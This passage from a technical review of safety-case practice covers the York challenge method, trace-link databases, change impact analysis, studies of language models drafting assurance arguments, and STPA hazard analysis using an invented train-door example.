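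Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that Leveson had given too much space to the Nimrod and too little to researchers who reported benefits. This is a fair criticism of the balance of her evidence, since one badly prepared safety case cannot show how a well-prepared one would perform. But Wilkinson found most of Leveson's recommendations sensible and agreed that no rigorous evidence showed whether safety cases work.

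In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins divided the objections to safety cases into strong and weak ones. They rejected criticism that assumes companies write safety cases only at the end of development, because established methods call for an early start. They accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

Other ways of assuring safety may suffer from the same bias. An engineer who fills in a compliance checklist also hopes to pass, and may read an ambiguous result generously. A safety case at least gives critics a written argument to attack, but it can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. Kelly warned in 2008 about diagrams in which the author claims to have "acceptably mitigated" all identified hazards and simply cites the hazard log as evidence. On the Nimrod, such a diagram would have cited a log in which 40% of the hazards were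 open.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

It is hard to measure whether a safety case prevents accidents. Major accidents are rare, and many other things affect how often they happen. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, and few can afford to assure the same system twice to compare methods.

Suppose that a typical aircraft fleet has two software-related safety events in five years, and that writing a safety case would halve this to one (these figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about two dozen fleets with safety cases and two dozen without, all otherwise alike, and few industries could supply that many.

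The research that Habli and colleagues reviewed was therefore mostly indirect:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eisner (2000) | Account of the Channel Tunnel, a large project that used safety cases | Reported success, but Habli and colleagues regarded such accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes |
| Health Foundation-funded study (2016) | Review of safety cases in six industries and their emerging use in health care | Found a lack of empirical evaluation |
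| Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), published by NASA | Literature review and interviews with practitioners | Identified seven claims about the benefits, including better organisation of information and clearer allocation of responsibility |
| Graydon (2020) | Development of hypotheses from the 2017 review | Proposed more specific claims that researchers could test |

The six-industry study appears in the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*. Its main purpose was to recommend how hospitals might adopt safety cases, so it was not designed to compare accident rates with and without them.

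The NASA study is the most directly relevant, but it could not establish whether the claimed benefits were real. The literature it reviewed included very little systematic empirical work, and its interviews recorded what people believed about their own practice. Many practitioners were positive about safety cases. Engineers who have spent months on a safety case may well have learned a lot about the system, but they may also be reluctant to conclude that they wasted their time.

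Graydon's hypotheses follow a template in which one form of argument gives a particular group of people more of a particular kind of value than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues welcomed these hypotheses as easier to test, but objected that the template leaves out the system and the setting. They also wanted researchers to explain how a safety case is supposed to help. For example, writing the argument might expose a contradiction and so change a design engineer's view of the system. A researcher could observe each step without waiting years for an accident.

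They sketched a study of aircraft software that would compare three approaches: a safety case in GSN, a detailed hazard log showing that all the risks are tolerable, and the standard documents that aviation software developers already produce. Researchers would survey, interview and observe the engineers to find out how well they understood the ways software could contribute to hazards. The researchers would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

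Including the hazard log lets the study test whether the argument adds anything beyond the inventory of hazards. Habli and colleagues suggested that the answer may depend on the system. A clearer argument might make little difference for conventional wheel-braking software, which engineers already understand well, but much more for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. They acknowledged that the study would be expensive and that industry might not fund it.

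Overall, they concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three worked at York, where much of the method originated, so they had little reason to understate the evidence in its favour. They added that weak evidence does not show that safety cases are useless, and that most other safety activities face the same uncertainty. They thought it more useful to ask whether a safety case does more good than spending the same effort on something else.

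### The York method

Hawkins, one of the three, later proposed a way to reduce confirmation bias without a new notation or tool. The top claim in the diagram is still that the system is safe, but the authors treat it as a proposal and have to look for reasons why it might be false each time they extend the argument. The method has six stages:

1. Write one level of the *risk argument*, which covers the hazards, their causes and their controls.
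2. Look for significant challenges to every part of that level.
3. Choose a response to each challenge.
4. Carry out the responses, then return to stage 1 and write the next level.
5. Have people who did not write the safety case review it, at milestones as well as at the end.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the safety case when something challenges it.

A challenge can take two forms. A *rebuttal* is a reason to think that a claim is false. The Nimrod's maintenance records, for example, rebut the claim that a coupling leaks once in a million flying hours. An *undercutting* challenge attacks the link between the evidence and the claim. The Nimrod fleet really had flown for 30 years, but it had not had the permanent refuelling equipment for all that time, so the full record was poor support for the claim that the modified aircraft was safe. (Later work on "defeaters" develops this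 idea further.)

Hawkins keeps the risk argument short by moving other material out of it. Reasons to trust the evidence, such as the analysts' competence, go into separate *confidence arguments*. Claims about how people will use and maintain the system go into *operational arguments*. Markers in the diagram show where each one connects. The separation is partly a response to Haddon-Cave's complaint that bulky safety cases obscured the main hazards.

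The example is an infusion pump that delivers insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Three context nodes define "infusion pump" by its design document, "adequately safe" as having reduced every risk to an ALARP level, and "routine use" by the user's guide. The hazard log has three entries: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Each gets its own claim. Before going any further, the authors look for challenges and respond to them:

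| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Add a confidence argument about the engineers' qualifications, independent review and document control |
| Somebody may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Rebut the challenge with pre-release tests that show the pump is tamper-proof |
| Staff may not use the pump as planned | Add an operational argument that cites the manual, training records and independent audits |
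| The hazard log may be incomplete | Add a confidence argument about how the team identified hazards, and an operational argument about how users will report new ones |
| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which are missing from the log | Add the hazard to the log and a fourth hazard claim to the argument |

The allergy challenge demonstrates the method most clearly. An author working only from the log would have written good arguments about three hazards and missed the fourth. The challenge about staff is also useful, because the hospital learns from it, before the pump arrives, that the safety case will depend on the hospital's training records and audits.

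Hawkins recommends keeping answered challenges on record but hiding them from the main diagram, so that readers can see the core argument and still look up what the authors considered. An answered challenge, like a closed entry in a hazard log, may matter again if the pump changes.

Some of the responses are weaker than they look. Tests can show that the pump resisted every kind of tampering the team tried, but they can't rule out other ways to modify it. Similarly, a careful process for identifying hazards gives some confidence in the log but doesn't prove that it is complete. Hawkins designed the simplified example to explain the method, and left the method's validation to future work on more complex systems and to assessment by independent developers.

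The method also relies on the team writing the safety case to decide which challenges are significant. Hawkins advises them to ignore trivial ones to keep the list manageable. But a team that thinks a fuel leak is improbable could dismiss a challenge about fuel leaks as trivial. The independent review in stage 5 is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but it can only do so if the reviewers read the safety case before signing it off, which QinetiQ's representatives did not do for the Nimrod.

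## Trace links between hazards, claims and evidence, 2010 to 2026

An independent reviewer of a large system has a lot to read. *Safety Evidence Traceability*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, describes a railway project in which one hazard log had over 500 entries and the safety requirements had over 2,500 links to six other kinds of artefact. Such projects typically have about 10,000 requirements. When an engineer changes one, somebody has to work out which hazards, claims and tests it affects.

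From about 2010, researchers tried to record these cross-references as data. A *trace link* is a recorded relation between two safety artefacts, such as "this test supports this claim". If a project stores its links in a database instead of in prose, a computer can follow them in seconds, which speeds up the third step of Kelly and McDermid's procedure.

### A minimal data model

The database needs records for artefacts and for links. Each artefact has an identifier, a type, a version, an owner and a status. The types include hazards, causes, controls, claims, evidence, assumptions and open uncertainties. Each link records the two artefacts it joins, their versions, how they are related, who last checked the link and the conditions under which it holds.

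The train door can serve as an example again. Hazard H-017, a door unlocked in motion, has three causes, so the team splits the claim G1 into three smaller claims, one for each cause. (The details are invented, as before.)

| Claim | Cause it addresses | Supporting evidence | Support holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1.1: A broken sensor wire cannot unlock a moving door | C-031 | Fault tree FT-009, version 2 | Door hardware revision B |
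| | | Interlock test TR-112, version 1 | Door software build 2.3 |
| G1.2: A false software command cannot unlock a moving door | C-032 | Interlock test TR-112, version 1 | Door software build 2.3 |
| G1.3: The manual release is shut whenever the train is in service | C-033 | None | |

With these records in place, the team can put questions to the database. The first is "which hazards have no current evidence?" In plain words, the query runs as follows:

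1. Take each hazard in the log and list its causes.
2. For each cause, find the claims that address it and the evidence linked to those claims.
3. Discard any evidence that somebody has withdrawn, that has a newer version than the link cites, or whose conditions do not match the system now in service.
4. List every cause that has no evidence left, with its hazard.

While build 2.3 is in service, the query returns H-017 because of C-033, the open manual release. When the supplier installs build 2.4, the query also returns C-032, because the only test of false commands used the old software. It does not return C-031, because the fault tree, which concerns the hardware, still supports that claim.

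The query has to check each cause of a hazard for evidence. If it checked only whether H-017 had any evidence, it would find TR-112 and return nothing, even though no one has dealt with the manual release.

The second question is "which claims rest on this test?"

1. Start at TR-112 and list the claims it supports directly.
2. For each of these, check whether any other current evidence supports it.
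3. Move up to the claims that rely on them, and repeat until there is nothing higher.

With build 2.3 in service, this returns G1.1, which is also supported by the fault tree, and G1.2, which has no other evidence. It then returns G1 and everything in the train safety case that depends on G1. If the laboratory finds that it set up the test rig wrongly, the team knows to start with G1.2.

### SafeTIM and SACM

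Nair and colleagues proposed a fuller model called SafeTIM, as part of a European research project on certifying cars, trains and aircraft. SafeTIM keeps separate records for a document and its use as evidence, and the minimal model should do the same. The same document can support one claim and undermine another. If TR-112 shows that the doors take six seconds to unlock after the train stops, it supports the claim about moving trains but challenges a claim about fast evacuation. For each use, SafeTIM records whether the document confirms, supports, challenges or refutes the claim.

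It also gives each artefact a status of "to validate", "valid", "approved" or "revoked". A change to a related artefact can send an approved artefact back to "to validate", so that somebody looks at it again.

To check SafeTIM, Nair and colleagues compared it with documents from one automotive and two railway projects. They found all of the model's classes and relations in the documents, though some were only implicit. For instance, the safety cases did not state their arguments explicitly, so the researchers had to extract them. They found no recorded evidence that counted against a claim. They thought this might be because they had seen only the final documents, and recommended recording such evidence to counter confirmation bias. The comparison shows that SafeTIM can describe real projects, but the researchers left it to later studies to test whether engineers would work better with it.

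A company that invents its own data model cannot easily send its safety case to a customer with different software. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM, 2026), from the software standards consortium Object Management Group (OMG), is a published standard for exchanging safety cases. OMG issued version 1.0 in January 2013 and version 2.3, the latest formal version, in October 2023. It released a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026, but it tells developers to follow the formal version if they want to comply.

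*Metamodel* here means a definition of the kinds of records and relations a safety case file may contain. The classes below come from version 2.0 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018).

| What the team wants to record | SafeTIM | SACM |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard | An artefact, such as one hazard log entry | No class of its own, so an artefact or a defined term |
| Support for a claim | A "piece of evidence" that joins an artefact to a claim | An "asserted evidence" relation |
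| Evidence against a claim | Impact set to "challenge" or "refutation" | The same relation, marked as a counter |
| Version | A separate version record | A field on the artefact |
| Owner | A participant, named in the artefact's history | A participant linked to the artefact |
| Conditions of validity | No dedicated field | An "asserted context" relation |

SACM describes the argument in more detail than SafeTIM does. A claim in SACM can carry a label such as "assumed", "needs support" or "defeated", which makes it easy to list the unfinished parts. But because the standard has no class for hazards, two companies can follow it and still store their hazard logs differently. They would have to agree on a convention for the first query above to work on both files.

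Software can also comply with only part of the standard, because OMG defines five compliance points, including one for arguments, one for artefacts and one for terminology. A tool that complies only for arguments may be unable to read the artefact records another tool exports. A file that follows every rule of the format can still have a false top claim.

### How engineers handle changes in practice

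Safety standards such as *IEC 61508*, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, require engineers to analyse the impact of changes. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), a case study at a maker of industrial control systems, quotes the IEC 61508 rule that the analysis must determine which software modules a modification affects and which earlier safety activities engineers must repeat. The standards give only general guidance on how to do this.

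Nair's team first reviewed the research literature, selecting 218 of 4,963 studies in the extended version of their review. From the literature they listed 49 basic types of safety evidence, which some standards would split into more than 100, so there is a lot to link. But published research mostly covers what researchers have proposed. To find out what companies did, the team surveyed 52 practitioners, who reported analysing the impact of changes mostly by hand and structuring their evidence with text more often than with diagrams.

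De la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016) later reported a larger survey in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*. They collected 97 valid responses from 28 countries and 16 industries between November 2013 and January 2014. They asked respondents how much tools helped when each type of artefact changed. An answer of "fully manual" meant, for example, reading documents and asking colleagues.

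| Artefact that changed | Share who traced the effects fully manually | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 72 |
| Safety cases | 56% | 73 |
| Safety analysis results | 41% | 76 |
| Requirements | 40% | 80 |
| Source code | 32% | 73 |
| Traceability specifications | 25% | 79 |

Tools gave the least help with assumptions, which is worrying because assumptions are also the easiest artefacts to forget. De la Vara and colleagues cite the 1996 loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 as a well-known accident that followed from poor management of changed assumptions.

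They also found signs that companies were not keeping their safety cases up to date. In the survey, 29% of respondents said that changes had affected safety cases in few projects or none, and the researchers found no strong correlation between changes to any other artefact and changes to the safety case. One would expect a safety case to change with other artefacts, because it cites hundreds of them. The researchers suggested that engineers may have written the safety case after most of the changes, or that the changes may not have mattered to the argument. Companies may also have been neglecting the safety case. The survey data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and writing the safety case late would itself be a problem.

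Half of the respondents said that insufficient tool support had been a problem in most or all of their projects. People with more automation complained about tool support almost as often as people with less (average correlation −0.15), and experience made little difference either. The researchers suggested that good tools would have to point out an effect and also guide engineers in managing it.

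The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. The researchers could not estimate the size of the population, and 17 respondents had worked in Sweden. The answers describe how often people remembered having a problem, but nobody measured how many effects they had missed. The data are almost 13 years old, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to industry in 2026.

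Safety experts interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) similarly reported "no effective mechanisms for managing change" in a safety case. Six participants thought tools, despite their limitations, were worth having for large safety cases and for impact analysis.

### Safety contracts

Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the search for effects. Omar Jaradat and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden used *safety contracts*, which state that a certain result follows if certain assumptions hold. The team attaches each contract to the part of the safety argument that depends on the result.

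*Sensitivity analysis* supplies the numbers. It shows how far an input can change before the result becomes unacceptable. In the earlier pump example, the original estimate for hazard H2 was half the limit. If the pump's rate stays the same, the cut-off valve can therefore get twice as bad, sticking once in 10,000 uses instead of once in 20,000, before H2 reaches the limit. The contract would read:

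> If the pump overspeeds no more than once in 100 years, and the valve sticks less than once in 10,000 uses, then H2 occurs less than once in a million years.

Maintenance staff who find that the valve sticks once in 2,500 uses can see at once that this breaks the contract, and they can follow the contract's link to the affected claim. If the valve instead stuck once in 12,000 uses, H2 would occur about 0.8 times per million years. The contract would still hold, and the team could record the change and do nothing more.

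The contract has to include both assumptions. Suppose one engineer calculates that the valve may stick once in 10,000 uses with the original pump, and another calculates that the pump may overspeed once in 50 years with the original valve. If the valve then sticks once in 12,000 uses and the pump overspeeds once in 60 years, each is within its allowance, but together they cause H2 about 1.4 times per million years, which is over the limit.

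Jaradat and colleagues demonstrated their technique on an aircraft wheel braking system. They showed that engineers can derive contracts from a fault tree, but they did not compare engineers who had contracts with engineers who did not. The method also needs a fault tree with believable probabilities, so it is of little use for C-033, where no one knows how often depot staff will leave a manual release open.

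### Artefact trees

A second approach compares two versions of the whole system. *Safety Artifact Forest Analysis* (SAFA) is a tool that follows trace links from a requirement down through design, code and tests to build an artefact tree. It builds one tree for the approved version and one for the new version, then shows additions in green, deletions in red and modifications in blue.

*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) described how to connect these trees to fault trees and safety cases. Its example is an emergency-response drone that must stay out of restricted airspace. One fault in the drone's fault tree is the use of out-of-date airspace data. The original design guarded against this by checking for new data continuously during flight. In the new version, developers saved effort by having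 the drone check only when it plans a new flight path.

SAFA shows the old design and its code in red and the new ones in green. A warning passes along the links up to the fault about out-of-date data, then to the top of the fault tree and the claim in the safety case that cites it. This gives a safety analyst a specific question to answer, such as what happens if the authorities close an area after the drone has planned its path. Without the links, the change might have looked like routine software cleanup.

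The analyst also needs to know why the developers made the change. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang proposed forms in the developers' own tools to collect reasons and alternatives whenever somebody changes a design decision or piece of code linked to a fault tree. Developers can explain a change better on the day they make it than a year later, but they also want it approved, so an analyst should not accept their reasons without checking them.

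The earlier paper *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Agrawal, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) tested SAFA with users on a related drone system and reported that the tool helped them identify changes that might affect safety. This is better evidence than a worked example, though the researchers were testing their own tool on a drone system from their own research group. SAFA can only follow links that exist. It also shows every change and leaves the analyst to separate harmless ones from dangerous ones, which would be a lot of work for a release with thousands of changes.

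### Recommendations from past changes

Companies that lack good trace links may still have years of records about earlier changes. According to de la Vara and colleagues, Markus Borg and others analysed over 10,000 impact analysis reports from one power and automation company. Borg's group then built ImpRec, a recommendation tool that finds past reports similar to a new problem report and suggests the artefacts that engineers listed as affected then.

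Borg and colleagues tested the tool by replaying 12 years of the company's reports. For each report, they compared the tool's suggestions with the artefacts the engineers had identified. The top ten suggestions contained about 40% of those artefacts. Two development teams also tried the tool in their daily work and found it useful.

ImpRec's ten suggestions include 40% of the affected artefacts, which makes them reasonably useful as reminders, but an engineer who looked only at them would miss most of the affected artefacts. The 40% figure is also flawed because it treats what engineers wrote down at the time as the correct answer. If they routinely forgot to list an assumption about the operating environment, the tool would learn to leave it out, and the evaluation would not count that as an error.

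The three methods would therefore catch different changes. A contract would flag the new valve failure rate, but SAFA would detect it only if somebody had put it in a tracked document. SAFA would flag the drone's new airspace check even if nothing similar had happened before, whereas ImpRec would need a similar case in its history. ImpRec might, however, point to a user manual that nobody had linked to anything. A company could reasonably use all three, but no one has compared them on the same set of changes, so it is hard to say which to fund first.

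### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can suggest links between hazard entries and test reports and draft the safety case's argument. This would remove much of the typing, and researchers and certification bodies have taken an interest.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA engineers Graydon and Lehman (2025) checked whether this interest had a scientific basis. They found 14 works. Seven proposed using language models to write arguments or parts of them, six to suggest *defeaters* (reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning may fail), and four to turn parts of an argument into formal logic. Some proposed more than one use. Only eight described a study of whether the idea worked.

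Some of these studies only asked the model questions about the notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. Graydon and Lehman saw little value in such questions, since the answers are in online manuals. A model may know what each GSN symbol means and still write false claims in the safety case.

In six works, researchers asked a model to reproduce something people had already written. In one, they asked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Human assessors judged that the model had "completely identified more than half" of the defeaters in the human version. It missed or only partly matched the rest.

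Graydon and Lehman gave two reasons to distrust even this result. The human examples were published before the models' training data ended, so a model may have reproduced them from that data. The examples were also small, came from academic papers, and left out much of what an aircraft certification needs. Graydon and Lehman concluded that the studies had not shown language models to be effective for this work.

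Models have improved a lot since those studies, and a current one would probably find more of the Large Hadron Collider defeaters. But a newer model is also more likely to have been trained on the published answers, so repeating the old test would provide little evidence of its ability. In a better test, researchers would plant errors in an unpublished safety case from a real project.

When a model suggests links, false links are much easier to fix than missing ones. As an invented example, suppose a project has 2,500 true links, and a model finds 95% of them but one in five of its suggestions is wrong. It would suggest about 3,000 links, of which about 600 would be false. Engineers could reject those by reading the suggestions. The 125 missing links would be harder to find because they would not be on the list. Queries make this worse because they follow several links in a row. If a path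 from a hazard to a test has four links and the model has a 95% chance of finding each, it finds the whole path only about 81% of the time.

Graydon and Lehman also questioned whether people could supervise the models well. Checking an argument differs from writing one, and little is known about how well people do it. They thought the hard part of a safety case was the thinking, which automation would not remove and might lead people to skip. They suggested comparing the models with cheaper aids, such as giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

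In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether people produce good safety cases because of the struggle or despite it. If an engineer only notices the manual release while trying to write a claim about it, having a model write the claim could make the train less safe. If the struggle is mostly with formatting and cross-references, the model saves time without reducing safety. Both are probably true of different parts of the job, which is a reason to let models suggest links before letting them write arguments. For now engineers should justify using AI, but Bloomfield expects the burden of proof to shift eventually, so that they may have to justify not using it.

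### Are the links worth the cost?

Trace links take a lot of time to maintain. If an engineer needs five minutes to check a link properly, checking 2,500 of them takes about 208 hours, or more than five working weeks. A company with four releases a year cannot do this for every release. Nair and colleagues observed that practitioners under this pressure may keep only the links a standard requires, which can make later changes very expensive.

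The people who analyse changes still seem to want more links. In the survey by de la Vara and colleagues, whose respondents were not paying for the traceability, 37% said that insufficient traceability had been a problem in most or all of their projects, while 16% said the same of overly detailed traceability. A sensible compromise is to keep detailed links for the hazards that could kill people and coarse ones for the rest, and to recheck a link only when something at either end changes.

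Rechecking on change catches only some of the links that go out of date. It works if somebody issues a new version of the test report or the software, but not if train drivers start cancelling a buzzer by reflex, because no record has changed. It can also produce so many warnings that people stop reading them. An engineer who has 300 links to confirm on the afternoon before a release may well select them all and click "still valid", and the database will then record 300 reviews that nobody did.

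The most serious objection is that a link shows only that a document exists. A link from TR-112 to G1 would look valid even though the test has nothing to do with the manual release. One survey respondent complained that a link had no explanation, which made it hard to know whether a change had undermined the justification. The remedy is to require whoever creates a link to write a sentence explaining why the evidence supports the claim, such as "TR-112 sent false unlock commands at 12 speeds and the lock held every time". A reviewer can disagree with that sentence, and can see that it doesn't mention the manual release.

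Reviewers can also estimate how many links are wrong. They could pick 50 of the 2,500 links at random, open the documents at both ends and check whether the evidence supports the claim. If five links failed, the best estimate would be that 10% of all the links were wrong, with a plausible range of about 3% to 22%. At five minutes a link, this would take about four hours, and the safety committee could use the result to judge how far to trust the answers to its queries.

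## Hazard analysis of complex systems, 2011 to 2026

A query over trace links can only return hazards that someone has logged. Fault trees and failure modes tables supplied most of the entries in older logs, but they can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. The Nimrod fire was probably one such accident.

One example in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When a ferry sailed, the rental cars aboard moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

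A more serious case occurred in Moscow in 2012, when a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, which kept the thrust reversers from deploying. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

An engineer who examined the anti-theft device, the ferry or the reversers separately would have found nothing wrong. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

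### Controls at design time and in operation

McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, proposed a framework for discussing such hazards. They wrote it for Engineering X, a collaboration started by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation. They call a system complex if some of its behaviour emerges from interactions and cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts alone. Even a small system can be complex in this sense.

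They also separate systemic failures from component failures. If a badly made brake seizes and a tyre bursts on landing, that is a component failure. They class the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as systemic because the unsafe behaviour came from the aircraft and its pilots together. The framework has technical, management and governance layers, and the 737 MAX had problems in more than one. Pilots found it extremely difficult to override the flight control software, and after the first accident the American regulator let the aircraft keep flying, a decision that a log listing only equipment could not record.

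The framework divides controls by when they act. Design-time controls include hazard analysis, simulation, redundant parts and independent assessment. Operation-time controls include monitoring, incident analysis and emergency rehearsals. Some systems can use only operation-time controls, because nobody designed them as a whole.

McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with the supply of protective equipment to hospitals early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The planned controls were stockpiles and emergency contracts, but some stocks had run down, and some overseas suppliers put their own countries first. Most of the controls that worked were improvised, such as hospitals reusing equipment, companies converting their factories and volunteers sewing scrubs.

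In the train door log, the second speed sensor (K-051) and the hardware lock (K-052) are design-time controls, while the daily depot check (K-053) is an operation-time control. The depot check is in place only while staff keep doing it, so its entry needs a next review date even if nobody changes the train.

McDermid and colleagues present the framework as a first iteration that is better suited to describing systems than to analysing them. The framework can help a team sort hazards, but the team needs another method to find them.

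### How STPA works

Leveson has been developing System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004 and set out the theory in a book in 2011. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen because a person or machine gives a command that is wrong for the circumstances, or because a correct command has no effect. The analysis runs as follows:

1. The team lists the *losses* it wants to prevent, such as deaths, damage or a failed mission.
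2. It lists the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case conditions. "Brake failure" does not qualify, because it is a cause. Leveson and Thomas recommend at most seven to ten hazards to begin with.
3. It inverts each hazard to get a *constraint*, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard.
4. It draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what commands whom, and what feedback comes back. Managers and regulators can appear in it as well as machines. Each controller has a *process model*, which is its current picture of the thing it controls.
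5. It takes each command and looks for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe if it is missing when needed, if it is present when it should not be, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. The team records the context, then inverts each unsafe action into a constraint on the controller.
6. It works out *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect. The controller may have broken, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad instruction, or its process model may be wrong.

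Every output has an identifier and cites its parent. A reviewer can therefore follow a scenario up to the loss it could cause, and an analyst who changes a hazard can find everything below it.

### A train door on wet leaves

Suppose that the operator in the train door example shortens its station stops to fit more trains into the timetable. Drivers start pressing the door release while the train is still rolling into the platform, to save a few seconds. The door control unit stores the request and unlocks the doors when both speed sensors read zero. (These details are invented, like the rest of the example.)

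In the control structure, the operator sets the driver's timetable, the driver sends a release request to the unit, and the unit sends an unlock command to the doors. The sensors report wheel speed to the unit. The analyst notes that the structure has no arrow for reporting to the operator how early drivers press the button.

| Identifier | Output | Parent | Place in the safety records |
|---|---|---|---|
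| L-1 | People are killed or injured | None | Linked to accident A-004 in the hazard log |
| H-017 | A passenger door is unlocked while the train is moving faster than 5 km/h | L-1 | Existing hazard-log entry |
| SC-1 | Passenger doors must stay locked while the train is moving faster than 5 km/h | H-017 | Requirement on the whole train, and claim G1 |
| UCA-1 | The unit sends the unlock command while the train is moving faster than 5 km/h | H-017 | Heading for related causes under H-017 |
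| CC-1 | The unit must not send the unlock command while the train is moving faster than 5 km/h | UCA-1 | Requirement on the door supplier |
| LS-1 | The driver presses the release early. The brakes lock the wheels on wet leaves, both sensors read zero, and the unit unlocks the doors of a sliding train | UCA-1 | New cause, C-034, under H-017 |
| RQ-1 | The unit must not treat stationary wheels as sufficient proof that the train has stopped | LS-1 | New requirement, and new claim G1.4, which has no evidence yet |
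| Q-1 | How often do the wheels lock when the driver has already pressed the release? | LS-1 | Open question, owned by the operator's fleet engineer |

The existing controls do not address LS-1. The wheels have stopped turning, so neither sensor shows movement and the hardware lock allows the command. The software also behaves as specified. Once the team adds C-034 to the log, the query for hazards without current evidence will return H-017 for this cause too.

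A good analyst could have found the same problem with a fault tree by including the event "both sensors read zero while the train is moving", but an analyst who wrote "both sensors fail" would have missed it. STPA makes finding it more likely because in step 6 the analyst asks directly how the unit could have the wrong value for the train's speed.

Parent links can also reveal a hazard missing from the list. When the team considers a missing unlock command, it writes UCA-2: "The unit does not send the unlock command when the train has stopped and there is a fire on board." UCA-2 has no parent, since H-017 is about moving trains. Leveson and Thomas advise treating a missing parent as a sign that the hazard list may be incomplete. The team adds H-052, "passengers cannot leave a stationary train in an emergency", and links RQ-1 to it as well, because an extra speed check might keep the doors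 shut when people need to get out.

The control structure needs its own version number, because the operator could change the timetable again, or lease the trains to a railway with more trees beside the track, without anyone changing the door software. An engineer can still find LS-1 by searching for scenarios that mention early release or wet leaves, provided the log still contains those words.

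### What a failure log leaves out

Many hazard logs were designed for component failures, and each entry needs a probability and a severity. Civil aviation applies this approach strictly. As Nick Tudor explains in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), European rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. This approach suits a failure such as a broken sensor wire, because engineers can test wires and count how many break.

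LS-1 fits badly in a form that asks which component failed. The analyst may write "software fault", which is false, or "driver error", which blames a habit that the timetable encouraged. The supplier may then test the software more thoroughly, although it already meets its specification, or the operator may send drivers a reminder. The entry also loses its context, the only part that explains when the command is dangerous.

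The probability field causes a different problem. The log's prediction for H-017 covers only random hardware failures, so adding LS-1 doesn't change it, and the hazard still appears to be within its target. If the form requires a separate figure for LS-1, an analyst with no data may enter a low guess, which would put the entry at the bottom of a list sorted by risk.

Leveson and Thomas object to such figures on principle because a probability calculation assumes that failures are random, and they argue that failures of software and people are not. They are right that the door software does not fail randomly, since it will unlock the doors every time it receives those inputs, but the operator can count how often the inputs occur.

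Suppose its data recorders show that the wheels on both sensor axles lock in one stop in 200,000, and that drivers press the release early in one stop in ten. If these events were independent, they would coincide once in 2 million stops. At ten stops per operating hour, that is once in 200,000 hours, or 50 times the rate H-017 allows for hardware failures. The true rate could be higher, because a driver who is running late may brake harder and press the release earlier.

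A probability is useful for judging a scenario that somebody has already found, but requiring one before the scenario can be logged is a poor rule. The form could accept "not yet estimated" with a link to Q-1. It also needs fields for the context and the parent, and a way to record that no component failed. Analysts can tag other uncertainties in the same way during the STPA.

Even good failure data can make a system seem safer than it is. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to direct smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not move. Readers could easily miss that link in a log with separate rows for the battery and the smoke system.

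### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas state, without giving figures, that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) report figures that only partly agree with this claim in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*.

Three groups of seven students at the University of Stuttgart analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system to write safety requirements for the software. Each group used STPA, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees, applying each method to a different system after two hours of training in it.

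| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: requirements found, as a share of the total from all methods | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Coverage: types of requirement found, as a share of all types found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

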